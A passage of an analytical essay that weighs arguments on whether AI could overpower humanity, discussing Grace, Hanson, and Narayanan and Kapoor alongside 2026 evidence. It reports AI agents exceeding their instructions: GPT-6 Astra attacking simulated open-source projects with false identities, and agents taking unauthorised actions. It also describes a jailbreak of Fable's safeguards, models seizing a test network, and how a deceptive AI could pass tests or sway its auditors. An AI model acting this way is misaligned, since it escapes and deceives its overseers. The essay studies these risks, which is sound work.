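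Employers may also be reluctant to put AI in such positions. Grace argues that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know their values or predict their behavior. A slightly misaligned system does the job a little less well, and even a perfectly aligned one is a risk for an employer who has no good way to check that it is aligned. If a goal-directed AI is only mildly better than people using less goal-directed AI tools, the people will often get the work where trustworthiness matters. Grace presents this as only one more obstacle for AI, which a large enough advantage in performance would outweigh.

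The same reasoning applies to how fast people lose control. If AI agents are only a little more capable than people with tools, there is less economic pressure to hand them power. Grace thinks governments or others could then more easily offset that pressure by subsidising human involvement or putting AI at a disadvantage in the economy. But competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that holds back while its rivals delegate to AI is immediately worse off, whereas the danger it avoids would fall on everyone. The reader who questioned the IQ evidence also thought that if AI gave one country or part of the economy a serious advantage, competitors might adopt their own AI systems.

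### The corporation analogy

Corporations already hold power that no individual has, which makes Grace's parallel between them and AI a useful test here. Written out, the argument about corporations is:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example economically.
2. The outcomes that corporations aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, because nobody can fully describe human goals or reliably give a corporation any specific goal.
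3. If most corporations have bad goals, they will take control of the future from humans, either rapidly or by gradually gathering power and resources, which come more easily to a corporation because it is far more intelligent than a person.

Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument do not apply to companies, such as the claim that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems by accident, but she doesn't think these parts are essential. Much of the rest is at least partly true of companies. Large companies do things far beyond what any individual can, seek power, and have goals that differ from humanity's. Something still restrains them, and it may or may not restrain AI.

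Grace suggests three explanations, two of which are limits on ability. Corporations may not be smart enough, or their goals may not be coherent enough. These limits would hold even if nobody suspected a company of anything, but it is not safe to assume that either applies to AI, because developers are trying to make their systems smarter and better at pursuing a goal over a long task.

The remaining explanation is that corporations consist of humans. Every company plan depends on employees, who can refuse, leak or resign, and who would die along with everyone else in a catastrophe. This restrains AI systems only where people still carry out some of the steps, so it would not restrain a firm run entirely by AI.

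Outsiders restrain companies too. Owners dismiss managers, courts award damages, and governments can break a company up. They mostly act after somebody has noticed misconduct, so these are forms of correction, and they apply to an AI that has a known owner within reach of a court. The law also gives companies the right to hold property and sign contracts. An AI that managed a company could use those rights even though nobody had granted it any of its own.

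In her sketch of a world where the analogy holds, Grace mentions another difference, which is that corporate goals overlap with human goals enough that many people are broadly glad corporations exist. That is a prevention objection, since it supposes that the goals were never disastrous. So people find corporations reassuring for several reasons, and some of those reasons weaken as AI takes over more of the work. The analogy exposes a missing step in the basic case, but it can't establish that AI will be as manageable as a company.

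### Hanson on owners and competition

In *AI Risk, Again* (Hanson 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition is the main thing that keeps organisations under control. He writes that a large organisation is in effect already a "super-intelligence" compared with an individual. Its leaders serve its owners imperfectly and take what economists call rents, which are benefits they get from their position at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Rents are higher in non-profits and publicly held companies than in privately held ones. Political and military leaders also take rents, and sometimes seize a whole country in a coup. Hanson treats the size of these rents as a rough measure of how badly people control their organisations, and thinks competition keeps them tolerable.

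AI-run ventures might be harder to control because humans would be slower and less competent than the AIs in charge, and more culturally distant from them. People at a greater cultural distance from leaders typically pay higher rents. Hanson thinks humans could tolerate rents two or four times as high, in an economy that might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. If, hypothetically, managers now take 5% of an owner's wealth and AI managers would take 20%, the owner would keep 80% instead of 95%. With wealth doubling every three months, the owner would make up the difference in less than a month. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but Hanson argues that humans as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the world.

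Hanson advises owners to think about how to control such ventures, but expects this to work best once they have experience with real systems, since someone in 1500 could have done little to prepare for controlling 20th-century organisations. The essay presents regulation as a threat to progress and gives law no role as a check on AI. Hanson's example is nuclear power, where he says rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have blocked most of the technology's potential for seventy years.

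Competition can restrain an AI venture whether or not anyone knows its goals, because rivals want its customers either way. Hanson's argument is therefore partly an objection about power, but it depends on the ventures being separate. If copies of one model run a thousand companies and share the same bad goals, a thousand coups could happen at once. Owners also keep their 80% only because courts and police enforce ownership, so the argument depends on law more than Hanson acknowledges. Competition among AI systems would stop any one from dominating the others, but it would not by itself secure a share for humans.

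Hanson mainly disputes the idea that one small AI venture could find a single innovation and suddenly become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The venture would have to keep the innovation from everyone else, become far smarter in almost every important area, and manage its own enormous growth. He calls this possible but very far from past experience. He also raises a correction objection, arguing that a transition lasting roughly a decade gives ordinary testing plenty of time to notice problems.

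### Limits that work without suspicion

Some limits are already in place and restrain a misaligned AI even if everyone trusts it, such as a bank's refusal to open accounts for software, a law that gives AI systems no vote, or a company rule that confines an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) to one database. Objections based on these limits are therefore about power. Other limits count as correction because people impose them after suspecting a problem, as when a bank freezes an account after strange payments or a company revokes an agent's access because of something in its logs.

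A standing policy of distrust, such as a hospital's rule that no AI may prescribe drugs, also covers systems that the staff have no particular reason to doubt. But such policies tend to loosen when nothing goes wrong, because each year without an incident looks like evidence that the system is safe. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well while watched because it expects this to serve different goals later, so it would produce the same record. If nobody notices those goals, the case for keeping the policy gets weaker and the AI gets more responsibility.

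Grace's sketch of how this objection might work out depends more on suspicion than it first appears to. In her scenario, many AI systems with various aims hold no property, don't vote, don't get paid and carry weight in almost nobody's decisions, and people are generally suspicious of them. Most of these limits are standing ones. But the systems are also very persuasive, and people can't stop them from communicating, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power, persuaded by claims that the systems are an oppressed minority who suffer. According to Grace, the main thing that stops the systems from winning is that people widely understand them to be "psychopaths bent on taking power for incredibly pointless ends".

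So in this scenario, people already know about the bad goals and are acting on that knowledge. Without it, the standing limits would last only until the AI systems persuaded people to lift them. An AI that hid its aims would seem a plausible candidate for legal rights, and a generous public might grant them. The scenario therefore describes correction that is working, though Grace presents it under the heading of whether intelligence brings power.

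### The US government withdraws two models

In June 2026 a US government order led to two leading commercial AI models being taken away from their users within hours. The AI company Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers.

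The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The reported concern behind the order was that people might misuse the model, not that the model had disobeyed anyone or pursued goals of its own.

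Politics may also have played a part. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack specifically on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

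The government restored access to Mythos for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access to Fable returned on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

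The episode is strong evidence that a state can shut off a commercial model, and sometimes will, even when its developer objects. Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, complied the same evening. The episode is much weaker evidence that a state would notice a misaligned AI. Researchers at another company had found a weakness and reported it, but an AI hiding its goals might give nobody anything to report. The order also only stopped people from using the models, which Anthropic kept and later made available again.

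Switching them off also caused fairly little disruption, because they had been out for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The disruption from switching off a model will grow as businesses build AI into systems they cannot do without. Anthropic has announced an alliance with the IT company DXC to integrate Claude into the systems that banks and airlines rely on, and a sudden withdrawal there could cause much more than inconvenience.

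### Wide permissions and access nobody granted

The argument that AI has only the power people give it is less comforting if people give it a great deal. OpenAI (2026) describes its "dots", which run on the model GPT-6 Astra, as "always-on agents built to handle everything". MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* covers a December conference where Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio said organisations were rushing to deploy agents without fully considering what data and systems the agents could reach. Nitin Pillai of Appgate, another security firm, advised against letting agents inherit their users' credentials and said organisations lacked a way to disable a compromised agent quickly. Both firms sell security products, so they have an interest in warning about these risks.

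Inherited credentials can make an existing limit on an AI ineffective. An AI may have no legal right to a bank account, but it can still make payments if it works under the login of an employee who can. Restricting each agent to what its task requires would restore the limit, and is one of the controls that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on.

An AI might also take access that nobody has granted. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI 2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6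 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and although the network ran automated protection software, no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) adds that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons and that the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security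 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

The test had no defenders, which makes it unrealistic for a well-run company but a fairly direct test of whether passwords, encryption and access rules can stop an AI on their own. They held against GPT-5.6 Sol but failed in all 23 completed runs by the two Astra models, which had a head start. A company facing a model as capable as those two would therefore depend heavily on people or software noticing the intrusion and responding. Breaking into a network is still far from governing a country. It gives an AI information and control of some machines, but turning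 those into lasting power would require banks, suppliers and people to cooperate, knowingly or not.

The models in this test were also doing what the testers had asked, but other AISI simulations looked at what GPT-6 Astra does beyond its instructions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't address whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they expressly forbade internet use. The prohibition mostly worked, but this model generally follows clear prohibitions, and a model with hidden goals might try to evade it. Some of the attacks also involved false identities and honest contributions made to build trust first, which suggests that an AI can sometimes get around people's distrust of AI by passing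 for a person.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security firm's co-founder, counts roughly 30 cases outside simulations in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. According to the piece, four leading labs disclosed these cases between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party.

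A government order to withdraw a model works only while the company controls the computers that run it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once people have copies, an order like the one of June 12 could stop the developer from distributing more, but it would not switch off the existing ones. Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate that open-weight models lag the best models by four to six months, so that open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's will probably appear during 2027.

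## AI as normal technology: limiting power and catching failures

Permissions, passwords and laws limit what AI can do today, but a skeptic also needs a reason to expect such limits to last as AI improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give one in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet, as normal. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

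Two of the arguments in "AI as Normal Technology" bear on the claim that AI could overpower humanity. The first is that people can stop very capable AI from becoming very powerful. The second is that organisations will discover faulty systems while those systems still have only minor jobs. A reader can accept either argument without the other, and most of the new evidence concerns the first.

### Capability and power

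Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate because it covers both capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power is what matters for safety. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools have given them the power to change the planet's climate.

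The fear of losing control assumes that growing capability gives AI systems more power and that more power leads to a loss of control. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that capability can be kept from bringing power, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping that even an AI with enormous power would not use it against humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably rise indefinitely, and want instead to keep it from turning into power.

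They therefore do not claim that there is a limit to what AI can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up to the essay, they write that a breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, nor should a disappointing new model persuade anyone of it.

"AI as Normal Technology" attributes much of the gap between capability and power to the slow work of putting a technology to use. Someone has to turn a new model into products, and organisations have to reorganise around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the whole layout. Learning is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve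 through repeated practice, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely put an immature system on every road at once.

The follow-up states the general principle that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A system that learns to reason ten times faster still needs a regulator to approve it and a hospital to buy it. Because these limits are always in place, this is an objection that AI would have too little power to overpower humanity.

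Slow adoption by itself, though, is only a reason to expect a delay in AI gaining power, and it applies only to AI that gets access when people grant it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company's network without anyone giving them access. Narayanan and Kapoor propose countering that kind of threat with better security, including tight restrictions on what each system can reach. They also expect AI to favour defenders, who can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. That may well be true for companies that do this work, but the benefit is smaller for those that haven't started.

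### The comparison with people who use AI

Apart from these outside limits, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not gain a decisive advantage in ability because they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Grace's point that people's tools are improving was an earlier version of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that human intelligence is special because we can use tools and absorb other intelligences into our own.

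"AI as Normal Technology" makes an exception for speed, which it argues is why people can now add so little to a chess program's play. But it also argues that few real-world tasks depend on superhuman speed. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest.

The chess example shows a weakness in comparing AI with people who use AI. Someone who copies a chess program's moves plays exactly as well as the program, so in a trivial sense AI never beats people who use it. But matching the program's play does not protect a person if the program is not really working for them.

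Narayanan and Kapoor believe AI will far surpass human performance, as it did in chess, in relatively few tasks. In many others, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and they think trained people are already close to that limit. As tests of this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. These predictions are not trivial, because they are about people with only simple tools.

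The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution did not select humans for the best possible score in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think people have achieved it. In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit. Better polls and better training reduce forecasting errors, and research done with AI might too. They claim that, unlike in chess, having the most computation gives no decisive advantage in forecasting, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can come close to the highest possible accuracy. Unlike much of this debate, this disagreement can be settled by comparing the accuracy of AI and human forecasts.

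### Forecasting

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then occurs scores 0.09 on that question. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model in its sample, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

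AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than outperformance. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

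Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized that human baseline in *Not So Fast*. It says the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams do better. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is particularly about teams. Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

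*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) supports part of this suspicion. After correcting for multiple comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August beat the market price it received. But the two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, so the result does not show that the humans had knowledge the machine lacked.

The complaint about old data doesn't apply to a contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, because its professional forecasters compete in the same season as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won.

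| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The humans' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Results like that are suggestive at best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens them to exhibition matches.

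The prediction has narrowly held so far, because AI has matched trained people but has not yet clearly beaten a team of them. Later results will be more informative. If people are close to the irreducible error, the bots' score should settle near zero, whereas a steady climb above zero would mean there was room to improve on human performance.

Measuring accuracy on each question also leaves out speed, an advantage of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor set aside. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. An AI agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel for another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI that is only as accurate as such a team can therefore forecast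 on a scale that no human team can match.

However, the contests mostly involve predicting whether something will happen, while anyone planning to take power would need to predict what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that experts he spoke to in November still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions, though nobody has measured the gap recently.

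### Persuasion

Evidence from the past year has been less favorable to the persuasion prediction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

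The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This did not significantly improve their results.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the restrictions, the AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well whether or not the claims were true. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed persuasion among the tasks where people perform near the limit and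 had said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but in text conversations speed accounted for most of the AI's advantage.

The last experiment measured donations, because opinions about policy are not actions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p. AI increased it by about 21p, more than three times as much.

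This does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They had already objected to almost the same experiment, an earlier evaluation that tested whether AI models could get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate voluntarily, so success is weak evidence that a model could get someone to do something dangerous. Their objection applies even more strongly to a £1 donation, which Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call low-stakes. Giving away a pound that a researcher has just handed over is hardly acting against one's own interests, and many donors presumably felt good about it.

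But the experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were near the limit of persuasion, a few of the best should at least have matched the AI. In the first two experiments, none of the estimates for 275 individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. A defender of the prediction must now argue that persuasion has a limit near the human level for high-stakes actions, even though it doesn't for opinions and small gifts. That could be right, since people are more careful when more is at stake, but it would need evidence.

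The self-interest condition also makes the prediction less useful as a safeguard, because a misaligned AI rarely needs anyone to knowingly act against their own interests. An engineer might read an AI's report on its own safety, find it convincing and approve wider access, believing she is doing her job well. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned AI could influence the people auditing it. Their own participants would have been poor auditors, since their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

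AI has been much less persuasive outside experiments like these. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

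The framework in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the difference. To be persuaded, people must first receive a message and then accept it. AI has become very good at winning acceptance, but it has no special way to make people listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in the real world, although every political campaign could now use it. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

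These findings are good evidence for the distinction between capability and power. The best persuader ever tested has had little visible influence, because influence also requires an audience. How reassuring this is depends on whom an AI would need to persuade. A campaign has to reach millions of uninterested voters, but an AI working inside a company already has the attention of its few supervisors, because reading what it writes is part of their job. It would also matter little if their confidence faded after five months, because a supervisor has to be convinced only long enough to grant access.

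### Small jobs before large ones

The essay's argument about correction starts from the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, in which somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the instruction literally, seeks power to make more, and eventually uses up the resources people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system the chance, because an AI would have to perform reliably where less was at stake long before an organisation let it make consequential decisions.

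Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down at once, and its makers would redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of correction a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

The argument works for a robot like that, because its fault shows in small matters as well as large ones, and theft from a shop is hard to miss. Self-driving cars provide some evidence. The essay describes how Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively and had worse safety results, lost its licence and was set to close, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

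Narayanan and Kapoor also give the less reassuring example of social media feeds. Critics have long blamed feeds for harming society, yet neither customers nor regulators forced companies to fix them as they did with cars. One reason, they suggest, is that the harm from a feed is extremely hard to attribute, whereas a crash is easy to trace to a faulty product. Getting a product shut down or redesigned therefore requires a visible failure that can easily be traced to it.

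Another case in "AI as Normal Technology" shows that a system can pass its tests for the wrong reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when the company checked it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The flaw involved no intent to deceive, yet the company's checks didn't catch it before the tool was used on patients.

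A deceptively aligned AI is harder to catch. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 90 are sound, nine are over-literal like the robot, and one is deceptive. The early tests catch all nine over-literal systems, but the deceptive one passes because it does whatever a sound system would do. The tests have usefully cut the proportion of dangerous systems from 10% to about 1%, but the chance that any remaining system is deceptive has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 91. Passing these tests, or a hundred more of the same kind, is no evidence against deception, because a deceptive system is as likely to pass as a sound one.

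Redesign is no better a safeguard, because it begins when something goes wrong, and in this case nothing has. Even if testers catch a deceptive system once, training away only the behaviour they saw could leave its goals intact and teach it to hide them more carefully.

This example assumes perfect deception, which would be hard for any system to achieve. A deceptive AI has to recognise every test, and on Narayanan and Kapoor's path to adoption, tasks become more important gradually over many steps, with no announcement of when real use begins. If the AI had an independent 1% chance of giving itself away in each task, the chance of at least one slip in 300 tasks would be about 95%. A long probation can therefore help, provided the AI slips and somebody recognises the slip as a sign of deception. If it looked like an ordinary bug, developers would probably just fix it and leave the deception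 undetected.

For probation to work, organisations also have to insist on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to make them do so, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. But security firms report that some companies now give agents broad access before working out what those agents can reach, which suggests that these companies are not insisting on probation. If an AI made few errors for its own reasons, they would have no commercial motive to slow down.

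### Deception as an engineering problem

On deceptive alignment, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already look for deception when they evaluate powerful models. They can also examine a model's internals, which an investigator cannot do with a human suspect. AI progress improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself. If detection fails, there are still defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure, financial controls and safety regulation.

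Examining an AI's internals is a better answer than the robot example because it does not require waiting for the AI to misbehave. It could in principle distinguish the one deceptive system from the 90 sound ones, which observing good behaviour cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that its value depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it. The argument therefore gives more reason to think the problem can be solved than to think it will be solved in time.

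Narayanan and Kapoor mention arrangements in which simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable but less reliable ones. A simple overseer is less likely to have hidden goals, but it is also easier to fool, and more so as the gap in ability between the two systems grows. An overseer as capable as the system it watches would avoid that problem, but if it came from the same training, it might share the same faults.

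Most of the outer defences are standing limits on power, though some, such as monitoring, still depend on people noticing a problem. When Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these defences in case correction fails, they are arguing that AI will have too little power. That is legitimate, but the same defences cannot count both as a reason why AI will lack power and as a separate reason why people will catch deception.

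In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor sound more confident. They write that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard. They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, sees such self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system. This is a reasonable reply about hospitals and factories, but a weaker one about deception, which depends on how well an AI can hide something and how well its overseers can find it. Self-improvement could change that balance even if no new customers adopted AI.

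*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of its popularity, but it isn't an argument against the essay. The more serious problem is that the essay's confident conclusions about controlling AI depend heavily on its predictions about what AI will be able to do.

### If one half fails

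Suppose correction fails because a deceptive AI passes every test, nobody can make sense of its internals, and nobody suspects it. Limits on its power would still constrain it for a while, because it would have access only to what its task required and regulators would keep AI out of some decisions. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take over more tasks and supervising it to become a growing share of human work. If the AI kept a clean record, people would tend to loosen the limits. Without correction, then, limiting power would do little more than give people time.

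If the limits on power failed because AI became much more capable than people with AI tools and could take access that people haven't given it, people would have to detect deception by something that can plan and argue better than they can. They would also still have to be able to stop it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this would work. They say the control problem is much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern", but that concern now has a basis, at least in text conversations.

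The argument therefore depends mostly on limiting AI's power. The case for those limits can no longer rely as much on the expectation that trained people would remain AI's equals, which has failed for persuasion in text and is in doubt for forecasting. It now relies on the plan to withhold access, secure critical systems and keep people in charge of important decisions. This is a stronger basis because it does not assume that human ability is near a natural limit, but it does depend on people carrying out the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and describe their thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction.

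Narayanan and Kapoor do not say whether their plan could work for military AI, a large area they leave out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. Armed forces have a strong reason to give AI real power on purpose, and they may do so before a rival does, rather than adopting it as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect elsewhere.

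## Gradual progress: whether people will notice and fix problems in time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect an organisation to catch a faulty AI system while the system still has a minor job. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already made an argument about AI development as a whole in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel said that if progress is gradual and misaligned AI is a real problem, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and have time to work on solutions. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he added that people will "presumably or hopefully" not continue with systems that keep failing in the same confusing way.

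Garfinkel puts no limit on how capable AI can become, and he allows that it may turn out to have bad goals. But his objection depends on several things happening in order. AI has to improve in small enough steps that some system with bad goals is too weak to do great harm. People have to see that system misbehave and understand what they are seeing. Then they have to fix the fault or stop building such systems before a much stronger one arrives. In 2020 Garfinkel knew of no examples of the early failures he thought people should see if the problem was real. By late 2026 there were several, so it is possible to check how people responded.

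### Optimists on gradual progress

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Bergal (2020) reports in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump. Shah's main reason for optimism was that people will probably fix problems as they come up. He later summarised four of the conversations, including his own, in the Alignment Newsletter, and wrote that all four interviewees found the traditional arguments for AI risk relatively unconvincing. AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, so their agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

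By "gradual" Shah meant progress without large jumps, which need not be slow. He pictured an AI with twice human ability, then one with three times, then one with four. He would worry if a few months at twice human ability were followed by an AI with 10,000 times. An increase from two to four times would be gradual in his sense whether it took ten years or ten weeks, but ten weeks leaves very little time to learn from a failure. Garfinkel's argument therefore depends on progress being slow enough as well as smooth.

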